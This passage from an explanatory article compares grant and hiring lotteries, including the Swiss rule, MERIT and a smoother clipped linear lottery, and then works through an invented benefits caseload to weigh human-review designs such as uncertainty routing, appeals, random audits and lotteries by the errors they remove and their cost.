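| Review data | Largest change under the Swiss rule, in percentage points | Largest change under MERIT, in percentage points |
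|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 53 | 31 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 63 | 32 |
| Swiss grant proposals | 92 | 47 |

These figures come from the most disruptive changes, so most one-point changes would matter less. A larger budget can also reduce an applicant's chances, because an extra grant lowers the line, which can bring more proposals into the draw. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to real proposals from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent.

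### A smoother rule

In their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues propose a "Clipped Linear Lottery", in which a candidate's chance rises steadily with their score:

chance = w × score + b.

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The organisation chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of places.

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and there are two places. With w = 2, b has to be −0.6, which gives chances of 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent. If a reviewer reconsiders and raises the second candidate's score from 0.4 to 0.45, b becomes −0.65. The second candidate's chance rises to 25 per cent and the third's falls to 75, without anyone suddenly entering or leaving an equal draw.

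Goldberg and colleagues prove that the changes in all the candidates' chances add up to at most 2w times the change in score. Here the limit is 2 × 2 × 0.05, or 20 percentage points, and the actual total is 10.

Stability has a cost, because the lottery sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate. With n candidates and k places, the expected loss in total score, compared with taking the top k, is at most

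k × (1 − k/n) / (4w).

In the example, this limit is 0.125 and the actual loss is 0.06. A smaller w makes the chances more stable but allows a larger loss. Except at very flat slopes, no rule that guarantees the same stability can have a much smaller worst-case loss.

The rule depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If reviewers use the scale differently, a gap of 0.1 may not always mean the same thing. MERIT may then be more suitable, because it uses only the order of the ranges. Goldberg and colleagues have not tested whether applicants would consider the smoother lottery more legitimate.

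### What research funders have found

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that review panels cannot accurately pick out the best proposals and that bias strongly influences their choices. They suggested that reviewers identify the strongest proposals and a lottery choose which of those to fund. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues similarly that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a certain quality, and that an open lottery saves time.

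New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. The Swiss rule sends few proposals to the lottery. When Goldberg and colleagues applied it to 353 proposals from 2020, it funded 28 per cent outright and put about 13 proposals in the draw.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, relies on chance much more. Since 2022, it has awarded its small research grants by drawing lots among all applications that meet a quality threshold. It wanted to reduce assessors' work and make the process less open to unconscious bias. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications.

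After four rounds, the academy's chief executive said that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying for and winning the grants (Times Higher Education, *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). Rejected applicants also seemed more accepting of the result. These are the funder's own interim findings, and the academy cautioned after the first year that later rounds might differ. If more people from ethnic minorities apply, more of them will probably win even if the draw is no fairer than the panel it replaced.

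A German foundation uses an access lottery, which draws lots before anyone reviews a proposal. In 2024, it received 6,033 short expressions of interest and drew 500 applicants, who could then submit full proposals. Reviewers assessed the 461 proposals that arrived, and 152 received funding (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*).

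Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68 per cent less than if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. A lottery among borderline cases would save much less, because applicants would still write every proposal and reviewers would still read them all. It would save only the time panels spend arguing over close calls.

Women made up 38 per cent of award winners in 2022, when the foundation took applications first come, first served, and about 47 per cent in each of the two lottery years. Other things may have changed between those years, and the comparison does not show how a lottery differs from ordinary peer review. Applicants who answered a survey split almost evenly over whether they preferred the lottery, but only 35 per cent considered it the fairer process.

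Other funders have dealt with the volume of applications differently. In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, announced eight measures, including limits on applications, triage by staff and AI-assisted assessment. The measures listed in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) do not include a lottery, and the funder stressed "the centrality of human judgement".

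### When a human look is better

On average, a lottery won't pick better candidates than the best available judgment. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder has a trustworthy model of how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average of the expected results of the choices it could produce, and an average is never higher than the best of them. A lottery therefore needs a different justification, such as fairness, saving time, or protection against the worst case when the funder has no such model.

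Human review is most valuable when it can bring in new information. Suppose 10 of the 20 applicants in the employer's draw would do the job well. A lottery for 10 places will pick about five of them. If a recruiter telephones all 20 and judges each correctly 80 per cent of the time, the employer will pick about eight. At 15 minutes each, the calls take five hours and add about three good candidates. A recruiter who only rereads the same applications, and is right 55 per cent of the time, will add an average of about half a good candidate compared with the lottery.

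For example, a recruiter could have asked the woman who scored 66 about the business she ran, whereas a draw would have decided her case as if no one could find out more about her experience.

Disagreement between retrained models could help an employer decide which applicants to call. A call may resolve the doubt if the models disagree because an application is ambiguous, but it probably won't if they disagree because two applicants are about equally good.

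Lotteries are also unsuitable when people don't compete for a limited number of places, as with statutory benefits. An agency with a borderline claim needs to find out whether the claimant qualifies. Similarly, Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately rather than compare them. The MIT News article *Study* reports their warning that randomising such decisions could harm people.

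An employer can also use both methods. Suppose the recruiter calls the 20 borderline applicants and finds seven clear acceptances and five clear rejections. The other eight still look equally good, so the employer can draw lots among them for the last three places.

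## One caseload under each design: a worked comparison

The following scheme is invented. Like a statutory benefit, it has no fixed number of places, so a partial lottery has no role.

Software decides 10,000 applications. It approves 3,000, all correctly, and rejects 7,000, 700 of them wrongly. The agency's reviewers can handle 700 cases. Like the reviewer in the break-even example, they correct 60 per cent of wrongful rejections and overturn 10 per cent of correct ones. They confirm 95 per cent of the correct approvals that reach them.

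The error rate of 10 per cent is near the bottom of the range that O'Rourke gives for American unemployment denials. No real scheme gets every approval right, but some come fairly close. Reviewers changed 1.6 per cent of the disability approvals they checked in the 2024 budget year, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. Officials made those approvals, so the figure is only a rough guide to how accurate software would be.

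### What 700 reviews achieve

The table gives average results, rounded to whole cases. Without review, there are 700 errors. Only opt-outs send any of the 3,000 approvals to a person.

| Design | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left | Rejected people no reviewer sees | Wrongly rejected people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 | All 7,000 | 700 |
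| Review of every rejection | 7,000 | 420 | 630 | 910 | None | 0 |
| Lottery among everyone rejected | 700 | 42 | 63 | 721 | 6,300 who lose the draw | 630 |
| Uncertainty routing | 700 | 168 | 42 | 574 | 6,300 whose rejections looked safest | 420 |
| Appeals | 700 | 126 | 49 | 623 | 6,300 who don't appeal | 490 |
| Draw among 1,400 people who appeal | 700 | 105 | 53 | 648 | 5,600 who don't appeal and 700 who lose the draw | 525 |
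| Opt-outs | 700 | 29 | 55 | 725 | 6,510 who don't opt out | 651 |
| Random audit that changes nothing | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 6,300 outside the sample | 630 |

Reviewing every rejection corrects the most mistakes, but it needs ten times the agency's capacity and leaves 210 more errors than no review, because the software is right on 90 per cent of rejections and the reviewer on only 87 per cent. A lottery among everyone rejected gives reviewers the same mixture of cases, so it adds errors at the same rate, but on a tenth as many cases.

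Uncertainty routing, the form of selective automation used here, sends reviewers the 700 rejections the software is least sure about. If 40 per cent of these are wrong, this most doubtful tenth of the rejections contains 280 of the 700 mistakes. The software would get 60 per cent of these cases right and the reviewer about 78 per cent. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the top-ranked 5 per cent of decisions found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent for a random order. That ranking used an estimate of bias rather than the software's confidence, so the result shows only that a good ranking can concentrate mistakes this much.

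In the appeals row, a tenth of the rejected people are assumed to appeal, a little below the share of Medicare Advantage denials that patients or their doctors appeal. If 30 per cent of them were wrongly rejected, reviewers reverse 175 of the 700 decisions, or 25 per cent. That is close to the 27 per cent of reconsiderations that changed the award for a UK disability benefit, according to the DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to January 2026*. When 1,400 people appeal for the same 700 places, the extra appeals are assumed to be weaker, which lowers the share of appellants who were wrongly rejected to 25 per cent.

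Opt-outs do badly because the people who use them here are typical applicants. Of the 700 who opt out, the software would have approved 210, wrongly rejected 49 and rightly rejected 441. Reviewers approve 29 of the 49, but they also approve 44 people who don't qualify and refuse about 10 qualified people the software would have approved.

Routing leaves the fewest errors of any design in the table, but the 420 wrongly rejected people it misses had no chance of human review. If they apply again and the software is just as confident, they will again get no review. The lottery misses 630 wrongly rejected people, but each of them had a one in ten chance of review.

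Hiring more reviewers would bring smaller and smaller gains. If the next 700 most doubtful rejections include 140 wrong ones, reviewing them would remove 28 errors, compared with 126 for the first 700. Only 5 per cent of the remaining 5,600 rejections would be wrong, and reviewing them all would add 364 errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that an agency should stop once the expected saving from the next review reaches zero, even if it has reviews left.

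### What the audit would record

If reviewers audit 700 randomly chosen rejections, they will mark 105 as wrong, or 15 per cent, although the true error rate is 10 per cent. Only 42 of those 105 are wrong, and the reviewers miss another 28 wrong rejections.

The agency can correct the rate with the formula for imperfect auditors: (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers.

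The correction also magnifies the margin of error. The recorded 15 per cent has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.50 doubles this, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent. If the reviewers recognised only 20 per cent of wrong decisions, the divisor would be 0.10 and the margin would grow to about 23 points, making the audit useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about LLM judges that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

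These margins are correct only if the agency knows exactly how accurate its reviewers are. If it tests them on well-documented old cases, the reviewers will probably look more accurate than they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the test cases by the same random method as the audit. The agency could investigate a random 100 of the 700 cases thoroughly enough to settle the right answer in each, then compare those answers with the reviewers' answers.

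### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies three assumptions, one at a time. In the column on better reviewers, they correct 80 per cent of wrong decisions and reverse only 2 per cent of right ones, including approvals. In the column on fewer justified appeals, half as many wrongly rejected people appeal, while everyone else appeals as before. The last column counts a wrongful rejection as five times as harmful as a wrongful approval, so the scheme starts with 3,500 units of harm. A minus sign means the design adds errors.

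| Design | Errors removed, original assumptions | Errors removed, better reviewers | Errors removed, fewer justified appeals | Harm removed, wrongful rejections count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty routing | 126 | 216 | 126 | 798 |
| Appeals | 77 | 158 | 14 | 581 |
| Draw among people who appeal | 52 | 130 | 0 | 473 |
| Lottery among everyone rejected | −21 | 43 | −21 | 147 |
| Opt-outs | −25 | 26 | −25 | 50 |
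| Review of every rejection | −210 | 434 | −210 | 1,470 |

Reviewing every rejection ranks first instead of last if reviewers are better or if wrongful rejections matter much more than wrongful approvals. It still takes ten times as many reviews as the other designs. With the original reviewers and the heavier weight on wrongful rejections, it removes less than twice as much harm as routing. An agency that can't carry out 7,000 reviews would still choose routing.

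The designs that use 700 reviews rank in the same order in every column. A reviewer who is equally accurate on every rejection does the most good when the largest share of the reviewed rejections are wrong, and that share is highest under routing.

But the routed cases may be harder for reviewers too. If reviewers correct only 40 per cent of the wrong decisions in that group and overturn 20 per cent of the right ones, routing removes 28 errors, fewer than either appeals or the draw among people who appeal. Those two designs might do better than the table shows, since someone who appeals can send in a document that neither the software nor the reviewer had.

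Appeals can also do worse than the lottery. Suppose the people the software wrongly rejects are often ill or struggle with forms, so only 35 of the 700 appeal. Reviewers correct 21 of those rejections but wrongly overturn 49 correct ones, a net increase of 28 errors. Appeals reduce errors only if at least 82 wrongly rejected people appeal.

The comparison also simplifies by counting every wrongful rejection as equally harmful. Suppose one applicant has a 40 per cent chance of having been wrongly refused £200, and another has a 25 per cent chance of having been wrongly refused £2,000. If paying the wrong person is as bad as refusing the right one, reviewing the smaller claim saves £36 on average and reviewing the larger one saves £150. Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the £200 claim first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), a paper on checking language models' answers, argues that the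 order should also depend on the resources each review takes and whether the reviewer can correct the error. A reviewer can fix a misread payslip in minutes but may be unable to trace an employer that has closed.

### Splitting the reviews between designs

The agency can combine designs. Suppose it first draws a random sample of 70 rejections, then sends 400 of the 700 most doubtful ones to reviewers. It keeps the other 230 reviews for appeals in cases no reviewer has seen.

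If people appeal at the same rates as before, the agency receives about 626 qualifying appeals and draws 230 of them by lot. Because routing has already found some of the mistakes, 26 per cent of the qualifying appeals are against wrongful rejections, down from 30 per cent.

| Use of the reviews | Reviews | Wrongful rejections reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most doubtful rejections | 400 | 160 | 96 | 24 |
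| Appeals | 230 | 59 | 35 | 17 |
| Random sample | 70 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 700 | 226 | 135 | 47 |

The mixture removes 88 errors, 38 fewer than routing alone, but its results suffer less if the software's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases are wrong. If only 15 per cent of the routed cases are wrong, instead of 40, routing alone removes about 4 errors and the mixture removes 24.

The agency can use the random sample to tell which of these situations it is in. Reviewers will reverse about 15 per cent of the random cases, compared with 30 per cent of the routed cases if 40 per cent of those are wrong, but only 17.5 per cent if 15 per cent are wrong. If routed cases are reversed hardly more often than random ones, the agency should give more of its reviews to appeals.

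One sample of 70 is too small for this, because the corrected error rate would have a margin of about 17 percentage points. If the agency repeats the process every month, a year's samples would reduce the margin to about 5 points, provided the software and applicants stay much the same.

Tax authorities face a similar choice. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service could choose tax returns to audit while estimating total unpaid tax. Even a 10 per cent random sample cut the bias in that estimate by a factor of more than 2.5. The 70 random cases in our comparison are likewise a tenth of the agency's reviews.

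A UK agency would normally have to hear all 626 appeals instead of drawing lots. Adding the routed cases and the random sample would bring the total to 1,096 reviews.

### What 700 reviews would cost

Published costs vary enormously, mainly because "review" can mean anything from rereading a file to holding a hearing.

For the 2026 budget year, the US Department of Labor (2025) planned for states to handle 1.29 million unemployment appeals with about 1,950 full-time staff and $234.8 million. That is $182 per appeal and about 660 appeals per employee a year, so 700 reviews would need slightly more than one full-time employee. The department budgeted about $38 for a human's first decision on a question other than earnings, such as why someone left a job. An opt-out would probably cost closer to $38 than $182, because a person decides the claim from the start. Neither figure includes support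 staff or premises.

In the UK, the DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the cost of one reconsideration at £82 in 2024–25. An earlier DWP answer gave figures between £81 and £113 for the three years before. These are internal estimates that leave out wider overheads. A social security tribunal cost much more, at £1,091 a case in 2021–22, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question*.

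Some American states set fees for independent medical experts who review health insurance denials. The Texas Administrative Code's *Fee Amounts* lists $460 or $650, depending on the type of review. The Washington Administrative Code's *Maximum fee schedule* allows $600 to $1,100, plus $200 if the case is urgent.

| Type of review | Cost of one | Cost of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| First human decision on a US unemployment claim | $38 | $26,000 |
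| UK disability benefit reconsideration | £82 | £57,000 |
| Check of a US disability approval | $168 | $117,000 |
| US unemployment appeal | $182 | $127,000 |
| Independent medical review, Texas | $460 or $650 | $322,000 or $455,000 |
| Independent medical review, Washington State | $600 to $1,100 | $420,000 to $770,000 |
| UK social security tribunal case | £1,091 | £764,000 |

The same kind of review can take very different amounts of time. The US Department of Labor's *Backup Material for Workload Allocation* allots 75 minutes to an unemployment appeal in Washington State and 319 in Puerto Rico. At those rates, 700 appeals would occupy about half a full-time employee in Washington and nearly two and a half in Puerto Rico. The allotments understate the work in some places. For example, the department cut Puerto Rico's own figure of 642 minutes by half.

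The number of cases also affects the cost of each one. The average UK tribunal case cost only £257 in 2013–14. By 2021–22 the number of cases had fallen by 83 per cent, but total spending had fallen by only 28 per cent. A small scheme with 700 reviews a year might therefore pay more per review than a national agency does.

An agency should also budget for people who lose their review and take the case further. In the DWP's statistics, 33 per cent of completed reconsiderations of first decisions led to a tribunal appeal. At the same rate, 231 of the invented scheme's 700 cases would go to a tribunal, which would cost about £250,000, compared with £57,000 for the reviews themselves.

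Official estimates can leave out the cost of human reviewers. California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. It based this on a software developer working four to six hours a day for 60 working days. If each review cost as much as a US unemployment appeal, 700 reviews would cost about four to six times the agency's estimate.

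At £82 a review, routing in the invented scheme costs about £460 for each error it removes, and appeals cost about £750. Reviewing every rejection would cost £574,000 and add 210 errors. With the better reviewers, reviewing every rejection would remove 218 more errors than routing, at about £2,400 for each additional error removed. That extra cost might be worthwhile for a benefit worth £5,000 a year, but not for a single payment of £200.

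Better reviewers are likely to cost more, though. On the routed cases, they remove an average of 0.31 errors per review, compared with 0.18 for ordinary reviewers, so an agency with a fixed budget should pay up to about 1.7 times as much per review for them. If it paid the tribunal's £1,091 per review instead of £82, the same £57,000 would buy only 52 reviews and remove about 16 errors.

None of these prices includes the harm that delay does to applicants. UK social security appeals took an average of 35 weeks in early 2026, up from 18 at the beginning of 2013, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* by the IFS, a British economic research institute. If the invented scheme had the same delay, the 126 wrongly rejected people who win their appeals would go without the benefit for about eight months. Routing would delay the first decision for 700 people, but the 168 it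 helps would never receive a wrongful rejection.
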